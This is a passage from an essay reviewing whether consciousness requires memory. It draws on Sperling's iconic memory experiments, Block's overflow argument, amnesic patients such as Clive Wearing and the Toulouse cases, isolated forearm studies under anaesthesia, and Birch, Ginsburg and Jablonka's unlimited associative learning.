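The first step is plausible, but it doesn't support the second, for the reason James gave. If a succession of feelings isn't a feeling of succession, then a feeling could be renewed from moment to moment without the person being aware that it was. An adult staring at a wall probably has some sense of time passing, but it is less clear that a person has this sense in the first instant after a bee stings her.

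McKenna gives a different reason to think that consciousness requires the experience of time. People go blind, but nobody seems to go "timeless". She takes this to suggest that our experience of time comes from whatever makes us conscious, and not from a separate mechanism that could fail on its own. But there may be another reason why doctors don't see such patients. Someone who retained nothing would forget the start of every sentence before reaching the end, and so couldn't tell a doctor what was wrong.

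If every experience retains part of an earlier one, as Husserl held, then nobody could have a first experience, because it would have nothing to retain. One solution is that consciousness has no first instant. Suppose a baby is conscious at every instant after noon, but not at noon itself. Then each conscious instant has other conscious instants before it, just as there is no smallest number greater than zero. Extensionalists have an easier solution, since they can say that the first experience is a short stretch with parts of its own. But if experience comes in separate pulses, at least one pulse must have nothing to retain, and then it is hard to see why there couldn't be more.

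Every experience may therefore require retention, but this is unproven. The requirement would also exclude very few creatures, because an animal that retained only the last half-second would meet it.

### Prinz and availability

The philosopher Jesse Prinz holds that consciousness occurs "when and only when" the brain makes a certain kind of representation available to working memory, according to a review of his book *The Conscious Brain* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. The representation must combine several properties of a thing as it appears from a particular point of view. It might, for example, represent a mug as white, round and seen from slightly above, with its handle on the left. Prinz calls the process that makes the representation available "attention".

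*Consciousness, Attention, and Working Memory* (2014) sets out his reasoning in three claims:

1. Mental states become conscious when and only when we attend to them.
2. Attention is the process by which mental states become available to working memory.
3. So mental states are conscious when and only when they become available to working memory.

In Prinz's theory, a conscious state must be available to working memory but doesn't have to enter it. A woman who looks down a busy street may be conscious of a dozen things and keep only three in mind when she turns away. The theory allows this, as long as she could have kept any of the others instead.

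So Prinz's theory requires a creature to have the capacity for working memory, because nothing can be available to a system that doesn't exist. The creature doesn't have to exercise that capacity by storing each of its experiences.

This makes the theory more plausible but also harder to test. If the woman can't say afterwards whether there was a red van in the street, the van may never have been available to her working memory. It may also have been available but not stored, or stored and then forgotten.

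*What is Attention?*, a post on the Brains Blog, objects to the second claim on the grounds that attention sometimes serves action without involving working memory. A goalkeeper who dives for a deflected shot has selected the ball from everything else in view, which seems to be attention, but she may have needed only to reach for the ball, not to hold it in mind. If attention can work like this, the third claim no longer follows from the first. Someone who thinks that attention makes a state conscious should conclude that the goalkeeper is conscious of the ball, whatever happens in her working memory.

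Prinz could answer that the ball was available to the goalkeeper's working memory, since she could have kept it in mind if it had gone wide and somebody had asked her about it. That may be true of goalkeepers, but it doesn't show that availability made her conscious of the ball, because in an ordinary adult almost anything that guides a deliberate movement is also available to working memory. *Consciousness, Attention, and Working Memory* argues that there is strong empirical reason to doubt all three of Prinz's claims.

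### Sperling's letters

Sperling (1960) reported the best-known experiment on this subject in *The Information Available in Brief Visual Presentations*. When psychologists showed people a group of letters for a fraction of a second, they could usually name only four or five, but insisted that they had seen more. Sperling looked for a way to find out what people had seen that didn't depend on their remembering all of it.

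He trained five people over several weeks. In the most demanding version of the experiment, he showed them twelve symbols for a twentieth of a second, in three rows of four. Each row contained two letters and two numbers. When he asked participants to write down everything, they got an average of 4.3 symbols right. With six letters, the average was also a little over four, whether the letters were in view for 15 milliseconds or half a second.

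Sperling then asked participants to report only one row. A high tone meant the top row, a middle tone the middle row and a low tone the bottom row. The tone came just after the display disappeared, so participants couldn't know in advance which row to concentrate on. Whichever row he asked for, they now got about three of its four symbols right.

Sperling reasoned as a teacher does when grading an exam. If a student correctly answers three-quarters of a random set of questions, she probably knows about three-quarters of the material. Similarly, participants who could report three-quarters of any row had about three-quarters of the whole display, or about nine symbols, available when the tone sounded. He calculated an average of 9.1, with individual scores from 8.1 to 11.0.

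| When the tone sounded | Share of the requested symbols correct | Symbols available, out of 12 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 seconds before the display | 82% | 9.8 |
| Immediately after the display | 76% | 9.1 |
| One second after the display | 38% | 4.6 |
| No tone, report everything | 36% | 4.3 |

After one second, the advantage of being asked about a single row had almost gone, so the information about the other symbols must have lasted less than a second. The psychologist Ulric Neisser later called this store "iconic memory". It holds more than working memory but loses it much faster. The usual explanation is that the tone let participants move one row from iconic memory into working memory before the rest disappeared.

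### Block's overflow argument

Block thinks that Sperling's participants experienced more than they could get into working memory, or in his phrase, that experience "overflows" cognitive access. Irvine, in *Memory Images*, lists Fred Dretske, Jerry Fodor and Tye as others who think that iconic memory contributes to the rich contents of consciousness. Phillips (2011), in *Attention and Iconic Memory*, identifies two assumptions behind the argument, which are the first two steps here:

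1. If a participant correctly reports three symbols from a row, she consciously saw those three symbols.
2. She would have seen the same symbols even if a different tone had sounded.
3. If a different tone had sounded, she would have reported about three symbols from another row.
4. So she consciously saw about nine symbols, although she could keep only about four.

If this is right, people can be conscious of something that never enters their working memory. That would refute the view that every experience requires actual storage, but not Prinz's view, which requires only that an experience be available to working memory. Any of the nine symbols could have entered working memory, even though there was room for only four of them. Prinz would also need to say that the participants attended to all three rows. This is plausible, because Sperling told them to attend equally to every row, but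 they didn't always manage it, and some admitted preparing for one row in particular.

Phillips rejects the second assumption. There are many cases of "postdiction", in which a later event affects how people experience an earlier one. So the tone could have affected what the participants saw, even though it came after the display had vanished.

His most striking example comes from patients with a poor blood supply to the parts of the brain that process hearing. A healthy person hears a very short burst of a pure tone as a click, and needs about 10 milliseconds to hear it as a tone. Some of these patients need much longer. One patient might hear a burst of 400 milliseconds as noise, and a burst of 500 milliseconds as a tone. The patient says that the longer burst was a tone from the start, not noise that turned into a tone after 400 milliseconds. So how he experiences the first 400 milliseconds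 seems to depend on what happens afterwards.

Perhaps Sperling's tone had a similar effect, and made participants see the symbols in the requested row more distinctly than they otherwise would have. If so, a participant who heard the high tone saw the top row clearly, and one who heard the low tone saw the bottom row clearly, but nobody saw nine symbols clearly at once. Adding up the three rows would then overestimate how many symbols a participant saw clearly at one time.

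This shows that the results don't prove Block's conclusion, but it doesn't show that postdiction explains them. The timing is at least compatible with postdiction. The tone stopped helping when it came more than about 300 milliseconds late, and some known cases of postdiction, in which a sound changes what people see, span several hundred milliseconds. But in *Perception and Iconic Memory*, Phillips accepts that postdiction can't answer every argument for overflow. He thinks the arguments based on experiments in which people try to detect a change between two displays fail for different reasons.

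In 2011 Cohen and Dennett sketched the reply that people experience a few things in detail and the rest only in summary, and in 2016 they developed it more fully with the neuroscientist Nancy Kanwisher. Somebody who glances at a tree sees a mass of green leaves without seeing the shape of each leaf. Likewise, Sperling's participants may have experienced a few symbols in detail and a general impression of three rows of black characters. This would explain why they felt they had seen the whole display.

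A summary alone can't explain the results, however, because an impression of black characters wouldn't tell a participant that the third one was an R. The details of about nine symbols must have survived somewhere in the brain until the tone sounded. Phillips accepts this too, but says Block still has to show that this information was conscious. The experiment can't easily settle whether it was, because a participant can describe only the symbols that have reached her working memory.

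Even if Block is right, it doesn't follow that a creature with no working memory could see the letters, since all five participants had working memory and it may have contributed to their seeing anything. It also doesn't follow that experience requires iconic memory instead. Participants needed a lasting trace of the letters to answer a question asked after the display had gone, but someone looking at a page that stays in front of her may not need one.

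### Working memory without consciousness

Other experiments have looked for working memory without consciousness. In 2011 David Soto and colleagues showed people a striped pattern very briefly, then covered it with another image, so that people often said they had seen nothing. After a delay, the researchers showed a second pattern and asked which way it was tilted compared with the first. People did better than chance even when they reported no experience of the first pattern.

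Darinka Trübutschek and colleagues published a similar experiment in 2017. A small target appeared somewhere on the screen, again followed by a masking image, and several seconds later participants had to say where it had been. They did better than chance with targets they said they hadn't seen.

There are two doubts about results like these. People may say they saw nothing when they had a faint experience they didn't trust. Or they may have guessed the answer straight away and consciously remembered the guess, which would be ordinary working memory. Trübutschek and colleagues looked for signs of the second possibility in recordings of brain activity. When participants consciously kept a location in mind, certain brain rhythms weakened for as long as they did so. This pattern was missing for unseen targets, which suggests that people weren't consciously holding on to a guess.

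But the researchers propose that the brain stored the unseen location through slowly fading changes in the connections between neurons, with little or no continuing activity. If working memory must keep information active, this dormant trace may be something else, perhaps closer to priming. And if working memory is a conscious workspace by definition, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no experiment could find an unconscious version.

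Even if these people did have unconscious working memory, that would show only that working memory isn't sufficient for consciousness. It could still be necessary. The results are a more serious problem for Prinz, because his "when and only when" is also a claim about sufficiency. If the target's location entered working memory, it must have been available to working memory, so his theory seems to imply that the participants were conscious of it. He could reply that they stored only a bare location, not the detailed representation from a point of view that his theory is about. That would protect his theory from this experiment, but he would still have to explain the striped patterns, since a pattern's tilt is much closer to how it looked.

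To show that working memory isn't necessary, researchers would need to find someone who has experiences but no working memory. People with amnesia don't meet this condition, since even LSJ can keep something in mind for a few seconds. A person with no working memory at all would be very hard to recognise as conscious, because she couldn't remember a question for long enough to answer it.

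## Memory of one's own past

People who have lost the memory of their own past can still hold a conversation and say what they see and whether anything hurts, so studying them is a good way to test whether consciousness requires episodic memory. A few repeatedly say that they have only just become conscious.

### Tulving's three kinds of consciousness

In *Memory and Consciousness*, Tulving (1985) paired three kinds of memory with three kinds of consciousness. Memory for skills goes with anoetic (not-knowing) consciousness, semantic memory with noetic (knowing) consciousness, and episodic memory with autonoetic (self-knowing) consciousness. Suppose a woman unlocks her front door. She turns the key the right way without thinking about it. She also knows that the lock is new, and she remembers standing in the rain last Tuesday while the locksmith fitted it. Only the memory of last Tuesday involves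 autonoetic consciousness, because she is aware of that event as part of her own past.

Tulving claimed that remembering an event in this way requires autonoetic consciousness. This doesn't imply that being conscious requires remembering events. On his scheme, someone who lost all her episodic memory would lose autonoetic consciousness but could keep the other two kinds.

Tulving's main example was a patient he called N.N., whom later researchers called K.C. An accident had left K.C. with very little episodic memory. According to De Brigard's *Episodic memory without autonoetic consciousness*, Tulving thought K.C. had lost autonoetic consciousness but had apparently kept noetic and anoetic awareness. So Tulving, who introduced the link between episodic memory and consciousness, still described K.C. as conscious.

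Tulving also thought that children under about four don't yet have a working episodic memory system, and that the system is probably unique to humans. His scheme still allows young children to have experiences, because the other two kinds of consciousness don't depend on episodic memory. If all experience required episodic memory, and he was right about children, a three-year-old who grazed her knee would feel nothing.

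### De Brigard's doubts

De Brigard, a philosopher at Duke University, thinks that "autonoetic consciousness" isn't a valid scientific concept, and that even if it were, episodic memory wouldn't require it.

One problem is that the definition of autonoetic consciousness keeps changing. In 1985 Tulving said that it gives remembering a flavour that imagining lacks, but he also said that people need it to imagine their own futures. In *Toward a Theory of Episodic Memory* (1997), Wheeler, Stuss and Tulving defined it, without mentioning memory, as a capacity to be aware of one's existence across subjective time.

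Another problem is how to measure it. Tulving gave people a long list of words, each with its category, such as "violin" with "musical instrument". He then asked them to recall the words, first with no hint, then with the category, and finally with the category and the word's first letter. For each word recalled, they said whether they "remembered" seeing it on the list or just "knew" it had been there. They said "remember" rather than "know" more often with no hint than with both hints. Tulving took "remember" as a sign of autonoetic consciousness.

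De Brigard cites later work that casts doubt on this. John Wixted showed that a single quantity, the strength of a memory, explains the answers better than two kinds of awareness do. Sharda Umanath and Jennifer Coane found that only memory experts use "remember" and "know" roughly as Tulving did. In a 2024 study, Andreea Zaman and colleagues asked people to recall events and then answer many questions about what recalling them was like. The "remember" and "know" answers grouped with each other and with none of the other answers. If "remember" measured autonoetic consciousness, answers to it should have varied with answers about re-experiencing the event or travelling back in time.

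De Brigard also describes people who seem to have episodic memories without the usual feeling. R.B., who was hit by a car while cycling, could remember particular incidents from his life but didn't feel that they belonged to him. *Making the case that episodic recollection is attributable to operations* treats R.B. as an "existence proof" that the memory can occur without the feeling. De Brigard is more cautious, because nobody seems to have published a careful neuropsychological report on R.B. He adds evidence from infants. In one experiment, 18-month-olds looked at the part of a screen where a mean-looking character had appeared the day before. This suggests that they remembered a particular event, but they were too young to report whether they also had the feeling that goes with remembering.

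Someone could reply that R.B. has only semantic memories of his life. De Brigard answers that Tulving introduced the concept of episodic memory to cover information about single events, so anyone who makes this reply gives up the original reason for distinguishing the two kinds of memory.

These criticisms make it harder to say what K.C. lost, but they don't support the claim that all consciousness requires episodic memory. The cases that count against that claim are people who have feelings without episodic memories. R.B. is a different case, because he has memories that lack a particular feeling.

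### Consciousness as a memory system

A newer theory connects memory and consciousness much more closely. In 2022 the neurologist Andrew Budson, the philosopher Kenneth Richman and the psychologist Elizabeth Kensinger proposed that consciousness evolved as part of the episodic memory system. According to Closer To Truth's *Budson’s Consciousness as a Memory System*, they think it originally helped our ancestors store events in a form they could take apart and recombine to imagine what might happen next, and only later came to serve problem-solving, abstract thought and language.

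This claim about evolution may be true, but consciousness could have begun as part of episodic memory and now exist without it. Similarly, two of the bones in the human middle ear evolved from the jawbones of earlier animals, yet someone with a broken jaw can still hear.

Budson and colleagues also make a claim about how the brain produces each conscious moment. When a mosquito lands on a man's face, he may already be swatting it by the time he feels it. They conclude that what he feels is a memory of a sensation that his brain processed unconsciously, and that "there is no such thing as a conscious perception of the present moment." The argument might go like this:

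1. The brain needs a few hundred milliseconds to make an event conscious.
2. So every experience presents the world as it was slightly earlier.
3. An experience that presents the world as it was earlier is a memory.
4. Therefore every experience is a memory.

The third step is doubtful. Light from the sun takes about eight minutes to arrive, so someone watching a sunset sees the sun as it was eight minutes ago, but she isn't remembering it. Budson and colleagues could answer that their case also rests on evidence that the same brain networks are active when people remember the past and imagine the future. That overlap is some evidence that remembering and imagining share mechanisms, but much weaker evidence that seeing a mosquito is a case of remembering one.

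Even if the argument succeeds, it concerns a very short memory. Boston University's *Researchers Explain the Neural Mechanisms That Enable Conscious Experience* (2026) describes a later version of the theory, by Budson, Hinze Hogendoorn and Donna Rose Addis, in which perception and memory have no hard boundary over periods of milliseconds to seconds. *Blurred Lines* (2023), a sympathetic commentary on the original theory, also presents its main value as explaining the puzzling timing of experience. A memory this short is closer to retention than to a memory of last Tuesday, so the theory could be right about how people feel mosquitoes without implying that LSJ feels nothing.

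Budson and colleagues accept this about patients like her. *Memory and Consciousness* (Madan, 2023), a reply to them, quotes their statement that damage to the hippocampus doesn't seem to disrupt consciousness "in the ordinary sense of the term". Their theory allows for this because it treats sensory, working, semantic and episodic memory as one "conscious memory system" that involves the whole cerebral cortex, so a patient who loses her hippocampus still has most of the system.

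This makes the theory compatible with amnesia, but it also makes the requirement much weaker, because a creature may need only a brief sensory memory to meet it. Budson and colleagues nevertheless say that disorders of memory are disorders of consciousness. They give the example of people with Alzheimer's disease, who often lose the ability to plan, solve problems and think abstractly. But people who lose these abilities may still have conscious experiences, such as tasting food.

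Madan argues that people usually retrieve episodic memories consciously, that they can be conscious without having episodic memory, and that they can use an episodic memory without retrieving it consciously. He regards the second claim as uncontroversial and cites patients with amnesia. He expects people to dispute the third, which requires a less demanding definition of episodic memory. Under this definition, an animal or person only has to retain what happened, where and when, and doesn't have to feel as if they are reliving it. Madan also distinguishes being capable of consciousness from what someone is conscious of at a given moment. A woman who isn't recalling her wedding isn't conscious of it at that moment, but this doesn't make her any less conscious.

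*Recognizing the unconscious* (Chong, Husain and Rosenthal, 2014) gives the third proposition some support. Across eight experiments with 144 people, participants could recognise things correctly even when they hadn't consciously seen them the first time, the second time or either time. If this finding holds, recognition memory isn't sufficient for consciousness. It could still be necessary, so only Madan's second proposition bears directly on whether consciousness requires episodic memory.

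*Conscious Experience and Episodic Memory* goes further than Budson, arguing that the hippocampus plays a critical role in producing every kind of conscious experience. One reason it gives is that people experience objects as located in a world that exists independently of them, and the hippocampus helps to represent such a world. If this view is right, people without a working hippocampus should have little or no experience. LSJ's case counts against it, unless the little that remains of her hippocampus is enough to support experience.

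### "I am now awake"

De Brigard reports that an examination of K.C.'s brain after his death found damage to both hippocampi and the areas around them, a lesion five centimetres long in the frontal lobe and another in the left occipital lobe. He had also lost his sense of smell and part of his field of vision. Because his injuries were so widespread, his case is a poor guide to which brain area supports which kind of awareness, but it is still relevant to whether a person with almost no episodic memory can be conscious. K.C. could even reason about the long-term consequences of his choices.

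Clive Wearing, a British musician, developed one of the most severe cases of amnesia on record after a herpes infection of the brain. He repeatedly wrote in his diary, "I am now awake", as though he had been unconscious until that minute. He also wrote, "I am alive now, this illness has been like death till now".

*Subjective experience of 'Stream of Consciousness Impairment' in three patients* (Servais, Gérard and colleagues, 2026) describes three people in Toulouse who said similar things. All three had autoimmune encephalitis, in which the immune system attacks the brain, and scans showed abnormalities in the hippocampus and amygdala on both sides. Negative scores in the table are standard deviations below the average for healthy people, and the researchers count anything below −1.65 as impaired.

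| | Patient 1 | Patient 2 | Patient 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Age and sex | 50, man | 45, man | 54, woman |
| Further details from scans | Damage extended to the left insula and the base of the left frontal lobe | Worse on the right; left hippocampus had shrunk | Worse on the right |
| General mental test | 21 out of 30 | 20 out of 30 | 21 out of 30 |
| Questions about the date and time | 3 out of 5 | 0 out of 5 | 1 out of 5 |
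| Drawing a complicated figure from memory | −4.49 | −4.49 | −4.49 |
| Recognising pictures | −23.5 and −25.5 | 8 out of 10 on an easier test | −19.3 |
| Memory of own life | Worst 5% for every period | Not tested | −3.5 to −7.97, worst for recent events |
| What the patient said | "It feels like I just woke up" | "I just woke up from a three-minute nap" | "I feel like I'm re-existing today" |

These feelings came suddenly and passed quickly. Patients 1 and 2 found them odd, whereas Patient 3, like Wearing, seemed to accept them.

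Servais and colleagues think that the patients are conscious at each moment, but that their experience no longer seems to continue from one moment to the next. They suggest that the brain normally links each experience to the one before, and that when it doesn't, the present feels like a new beginning.

The first half of this interpretation is convincing. Each patient was awake, answered questions and described what was happening to them. Patient 1 said his perceptions felt "immediate and novel", which he would be unlikely to say if he weren't perceiving anything. The staff would probably have noticed if the patients had been unconscious a few minutes earlier, and the researchers report no episodes of unresponsiveness in Patients 1 and 2. Epileptic seizures could cause gaps in consciousness, but recordings of these two men's brain activity showed no signs of epilepsy. Patient 3 did have a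 form of epilepsy, so her case is less clear.

The second half is harder to assess, because "continuity is impaired" could mean two things. The patients' experience might break up as it happens, or it might flow normally and they then forget it. A healthy person who wakes from a nap and remembers nothing of the last half hour concludes that she was asleep. An amnesic patient with the same gap in memory could conclude the same, even though he spent the half hour chatting to a nurse. On this second reading, he has lost the memory of his stream of consciousness, but the stream itself may be intact.

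The patients' remaining abilities fit the second account rather well. Patient 2 forgot things within seconds or minutes, but he could finish a sentence, so he probably remembered how it began. If every moment had been cut off from the one before, it is hard to see how he could have told anyone about it. A complete break would also presumably affect every moment, whereas the patients felt that they were waking up only from time to time. But forgetting can't be the whole explanation. People with Alzheimer's disease or Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder that follows a lack of vitamin B1, also forget a great deal, but they don't typically say that they have just become conscious.

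H.M., whose surgeon removed the hippocampus and nearby tissue on both sides of his brain, often said that his state was "like waking from a dream." Servais and colleagues note that this sounds similar, but they can't tell whether he had the same sudden feeling. They suggest that only some patients have it because the damage may need to be sudden, so that the brain has no time to adapt, or may need to affect a wider network that includes the thalamus. Wilson, Kopelman and Kapur (2008), in *Prominent and persistent loss of self-awareness in amnesia*, ask whether a related condition is a delusion, impaired consciousness or a way of coping.

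Servais and colleagues present their cases as a source of hypotheses, and they didn't systematically test how well the patients judged the passage of time. Such tests might help distinguish the two accounts. For example, if Patient 2 could judge the length of a ten-second sound normally, his experience was probably continuous for at least ten seconds.

### What amnesic patients keep

The patients in Toulouse could still speak, recognise objects and carry out skilled movements, so they had kept much of their semantic memory and at least some of their skills. They could also answer questions, which requires holding the question in mind for a few seconds. Patient 2 did well at recognising pictures he had seen shortly before.

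Their cases can't refute the claim that consciousness requires retention, working memory, some knowledge of the world or some learned skills. Like LSJ's case, they leave open whether a brain needs episodic memory to first become conscious. De Brigard also warns against assuming that amnesia leaves skills untouched. H.M. is famous for learning new skills, but he failed at many tasks that should have been easy with normal memory for skills, and he did worse than healthy people on others.

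The cases count against the claim that a person must currently be able to remember events from her own past to be conscious. The less of this ability the patients had left, the stronger this evidence is. Patient 2 scored 3 out of 10 on a simple test of remembering five words, so he hadn't lost all memory. All three patients got the same score for drawing the figure from memory, which may only mean they hit the bottom of the scale. LSJ is a better case because her interviewers tested her memory of her own life at length and found no specific event she could recall.

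A defender of the requirement could say that these patients do form episodic memories but lose them within a minute. This is possible, and it would fit Budson's theory, which describes consciousness as the "write" function of episodic memory. But then consciousness would require only a memory that lasts under a minute, which a person could have without being able to recall anything about her own life.

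### Squeezing a hand under anaesthesia

Researchers can also use general anaesthesia to study experience without lasting memory. Surgical patients often receive a drug that paralyses their muscles, so a patient who became conscious couldn't move or speak. In the isolated forearm technique, which Michael Tunstall introduced in the 1970s, an anaesthetist inflates a cuff around the patient's arm before giving the paralysing drug. The cuff keeps the drug out of the forearm, so a conscious patient can still squeeze that hand when the anaesthetist asks her to.

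Sanders and colleagues tried this with 260 adults at six hospitals, soon after staff had inserted a breathing tube. As they report in *Incidence of Connected Consciousness after Tracheal Intubation* (2017), 12 patients (4.6%) responded. Five of the 12 squeezed a second time to signal that they were in pain. The researchers later questioned 253 participants, none of whom remembered anything from the operation.

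In a 2023 study, Richard Lennertz and colleagues repeated the test with younger adults, aged 18 to 40. Of the 338 participants, 37 (11%) responded, and Medical Brief reports that about half of these indicated pain. According to Scimex's *During general anaesthesia, 1 in 10 people may be ‘conscious’ following intubation*, nobody remembered the commands, though one participant clearly recalled the surgery.

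If the people who squeezed were conscious, then a person can have an experience, even a painful one, and be unable to recall it later. But they may not have been conscious, since a hand might twitch at the sound of any voice. To check for this, Lennertz and colleagues also read participants a nonsense statement. Thirteen people responded to the command and not to the nonsense, while four did the reverse. If squeezes had nothing to do with what the voice said, each of these 17 people would have been equally likely to fall into either group, and a split at least as uneven as 13 to 4 would occur about 4.9% of the time. This is modest evidence that some participants understood the command. The four who squeezed only after the nonsense may have been twitching, or they may have been conscious and confused.

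Understanding a command might be unconscious. People with blindsight can correctly answer questions about a line they say they don't see. *Human consciousness and cognition go hand in hand* argues that most purposeful human behaviour probably does need consciousness, partly because people who report no trace of a stimulus tend to do no better than chance when asked about it. Soto's and Trübutschek's experiments with unseen patterns and targets suggest otherwise, but their participants only had to make a simple guess. A patient who squeezes a second time because she is in pain has to understand a sentence, check how she feels and choose her response, so an unconscious explanation is less likely.

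*Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness* points out that patients in these studies didn't move the free hand of their own accord, though one might expect someone who had woken during surgery to do so to alert the staff. Perhaps they processed the words without experiencing anything. However, the drugs could also leave a person conscious but passive, like someone half asleep who speaks only when spoken to. Such a patient may not even know that one of her hands can move.

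The best explanation seems to be that at least some of the people who signalled pain felt it. People make the same kind of inference, from access to experience, when LSJ names a kettle, so anyone who accepts it for LSJ but not for the people who signalled pain should explain why.

Even so, the studies test only one sort of memory. Participants had to remember the command long enough to obey it, and they needed semantic memory to understand it. Nobody asked whether they could recall their childhoods at the time, so they may have been able to. The results therefore count against Richet if he meant that a sensation must be available for later recall, but not if he required only a few seconds of reverberation.

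### Forgotten or never felt

A patient who wakes up and remembers nothing may have had no experience, or she may have had one and forgotten it. Her missing memory does little to show which, because we would expect it in both cases.

Having no memory of an experience is good evidence that it didn't happen only if the person would probably have remembered it. Suppose that 5% of patients are conscious at some point during an operation, and that because of the drugs only 1% of those patients remember it. Of 10,000 patients, 500 are conscious and 5 remember. Of the 9,995 who remember nothing, 495 were conscious, so a patient's lack of memory lowers the probability that she was conscious only from 5% to 4.95%. If the drugs had no effect on memory and 90% of conscious patients remembered, the probability would fall to about 0.5%.

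The patients in Toulouse faced the same problem in judging their own past. A healthy person with no memory of the last few minutes could reasonably conclude that she had been asleep or unconscious. But these patients' memories had become so poor that such a gap was almost no evidence of that. Wearing's diary is better evidence of his past consciousness than his memory was. Each time he wrote that he was awake, he left a record that he had been conscious before his next awakening.

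To find out whether someone had an experience they later forgot, researchers need evidence from the time or very soon afterwards. *General Anesthesia* says that asking people only after they recover misses many events that leave no explicit memory, which is why the isolated forearm is useful. Sanders and colleagues also found bodily signs of stress in half of the people who squeezed, compared with 2.4% of those who didn't. These signs can occur without consciousness, so they are weaker evidence than a squeeze. Brain recordings can also mislead, since *Frontal alpha-delta EEG does not preclude volitional response during anaesthesia* (Gaskell, Hight and colleagues, 2017) found that patients could respond to a command while their frontal brain waves showed a pattern typical of anaesthesia.

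Another approach is to ask sooner. In the experiments in *Foundations of Human Consciousness*, researchers gave healthy men an anaesthetic until they stopped responding, then woke them and interviewed them immediately. Most described some kind of experience. In *Decreased Thalamic Activity Is a Correlate for Disconnectedness during Anesthesia*, of the unresponsive people whom the researchers managed to interview, 4 of 11 reported dreams or other experiences after propofol, 15 of 18 after dexmedetomidine and 5 of 11 after sevoflurane. None of them described anything going on around them.

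The other 16 of the 40 reported nothing. Some of them may have had no experience, and others may have forgotten a dream before the first question. A few of those who reported a dream could have had it while they were waking up. Interviewing people sooner makes both mistakes less likely but can't rule them out, because even the quickest interview depends on the person's memory.

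## Learning

A person who can't recall an experience may still have been changed by it, as LSJ was by her viola practice. So even if consciousness doesn't require episodic memory, it might require learning, in the broad sense of being changed by what happens to you. Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka treat one sophisticated kind of learning as evidence that an animal is conscious. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel makes the much stronger claim that nothing is conscious unless it is constantly learning.

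### Unlimited associative learning

In associative learning, an animal learns that one thing goes with another, as when a dog learns that the sound of a tin opener means food. The simplest kinds are poor evidence of consciousness. *In Search of the Origins of Consciousness* (Birch, 2019) describes experiments in which rats with severed spinal cords learned to avoid electric shocks to their legs, although no information about the shocks could reach their brains.

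Ginsburg and Jablonka therefore look for "unlimited associative learning", which is so open-ended that no animal could live long enough to form every association it is capable of. The philosopher Jonathan Birch, who wrote that review, later joined them in setting out the idea. *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness* (Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka, 2020) lists five features, which the table illustrates with a blackbird that gets stung.

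| Feature | What the blackbird can do |
| --- | --- |
| Compound stimuli | Learn to avoid things that are black and yellow and buzz, but not everything yellow or everything that buzzes |
| Novel stimuli | Learn this about an insect it has never met and has no inborn reaction to |
| Second-order conditioning | Learn to avoid the smell of a bush that goes with the insects, though nothing has stung it there |
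| Trace conditioning | Learn the connection even if the insect has gone before the pain starts |
| Flexible values | Soon start eating the insects if they become harmless |

### A marker of consciousness, not a part of it

Birch and colleagues borrow their method from research on the origin of life. Biologists disagree about what life is, but they agree that anything with metabolism, growth, reproduction and a few other capacities is alive. They can then look for a "transition marker", Birch and colleagues' term for a single feature that could not have arisen without all of these capacities. One candidate is heredity that allows endless variation, as DNA does. If such heredity existed at some date, life had begun by then.

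They list eight capacities that they expect most researchers to accept as jointly sufficient for consciousness in a living organism. Such an organism broadcasts information widely among its internal systems, perceives whole objects, attends selectively, represents the world and its own body, integrates information over time, evaluates things as good or bad, acts through a body, and distinguishes itself from everything else. They argue that unlimited associative learning plausibly requires all eight. For example, the blackbird needs to combine colour and sound to learn about the insect, and to evaluate the sting as bad.

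Birch and colleagues think that the mechanisms behind unlimited associative learning make up consciousness in living things, while the learning itself only shows that the mechanisms are there. They say that an animal without this kind of learning may still be conscious. Similarly, a daily newspaper shows that some people in a town can read, but it isn't part of their ability to read, and people could read before there were newspapers.

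Birch and colleagues' list of eight looks similar to McKenzie's list of six, but McKenzie concludes that a creature isn't conscious if it lacks even one item, while Birch and colleagues conclude that a creature is conscious if it has every item. They don't claim that any item is necessary, so they avoid the circular argument about penguins, but their proposal can't support the claim that consciousness requires learning, memory or anything else on the list.

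### Imaginative animals

Ginsburg and Jablonka place imagination at a later stage than minimal consciousness. *The Transition to Minimal Consciousness through the Evolution of Associative Learning* (Bronfman, Ginsburg and Jablonka, 2016), an earlier statement of the theory, describes minimal consciousness as sentience, which includes any sensory experience, such as seeing, pain or hunger. In *The Futures of the Past: The Evolution of Imaginative Animals*, Zacks, Ginsburg and Jablonka then argue that full imaginative consciousness, which enables an animal to plan, can be regarded as a further major transition in the evolution of cognition. They treat a simple form of episodic memory as one of the core capacities of imaginative consciousness.

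If imaginative consciousness came later, then some animals had experiences before any animal could imagine or plan in this full sense. On this account, a fish could feel hungry without being able to picture its next meal. The account doesn't prove that such fish exist, but it shows that a theory can make learning central without requiring imagination. It may be hard to tell which animals have reached the later stage. KLI's *New Publication* (2026), a notice from a research institute in Austria, reports Zacks and Jablonka's view that behavioural tests haven't been enough to establish how much other animals imagine.

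### Doubts about the marker

The marker works only if unlimited associative learning never happens without consciousness, and Birch pointed out in his review that nobody had tested this directly. Some components of this learning seem to occur unconsciously. In one experiment, researchers showed people pictures, including some of wallabies, too briefly to be consciously seen, and gave them an electric shock as each picture disappeared. The pictures came to trigger signs of fear in the participants' skin. The wallabies were novel, compound stimuli, so the experiment suggests that the first two features in the table don't require consciousness. It didn't test whether participants could then associate something else with a wallaby they hadn't consciously seen.

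Evidence from animals has a similar gap. Honey bees can learn about novel, compound patterns and can do second-order conditioning with smells, but when Birch wrote his review, nobody had tested whether they could do both at once. Two simpler mechanisms may produce these abilities separately, without either amounting to unlimited associative learning.

Other critics object to the list of capacities. According to higher-order theories, a state is conscious only if the creature represents itself as being in that state, so an animal could have all eight capacities and feel nothing. Birch and colleagues reply that these theorists haven't given convincing evidence that such self-representation is needed. But the marker was supposed to rest on a consensus, and researchers disagree on this point. *Learning and the biology of consciousness* accepts that the eight capacities matter for the evolution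 of consciousness but suggests that unlimited associative learning may have a more limited role.

Birch and colleagues also predict that the experience of a stimulus and the ability to learn about it in this way "should come and go together". For example, a patient with blindsight should be unable to do trace conditioning with a light in his blind area. This goes further than calling the learning a positive marker, because it implies that a person who can't learn about a stimulus in this way doesn't experience it.

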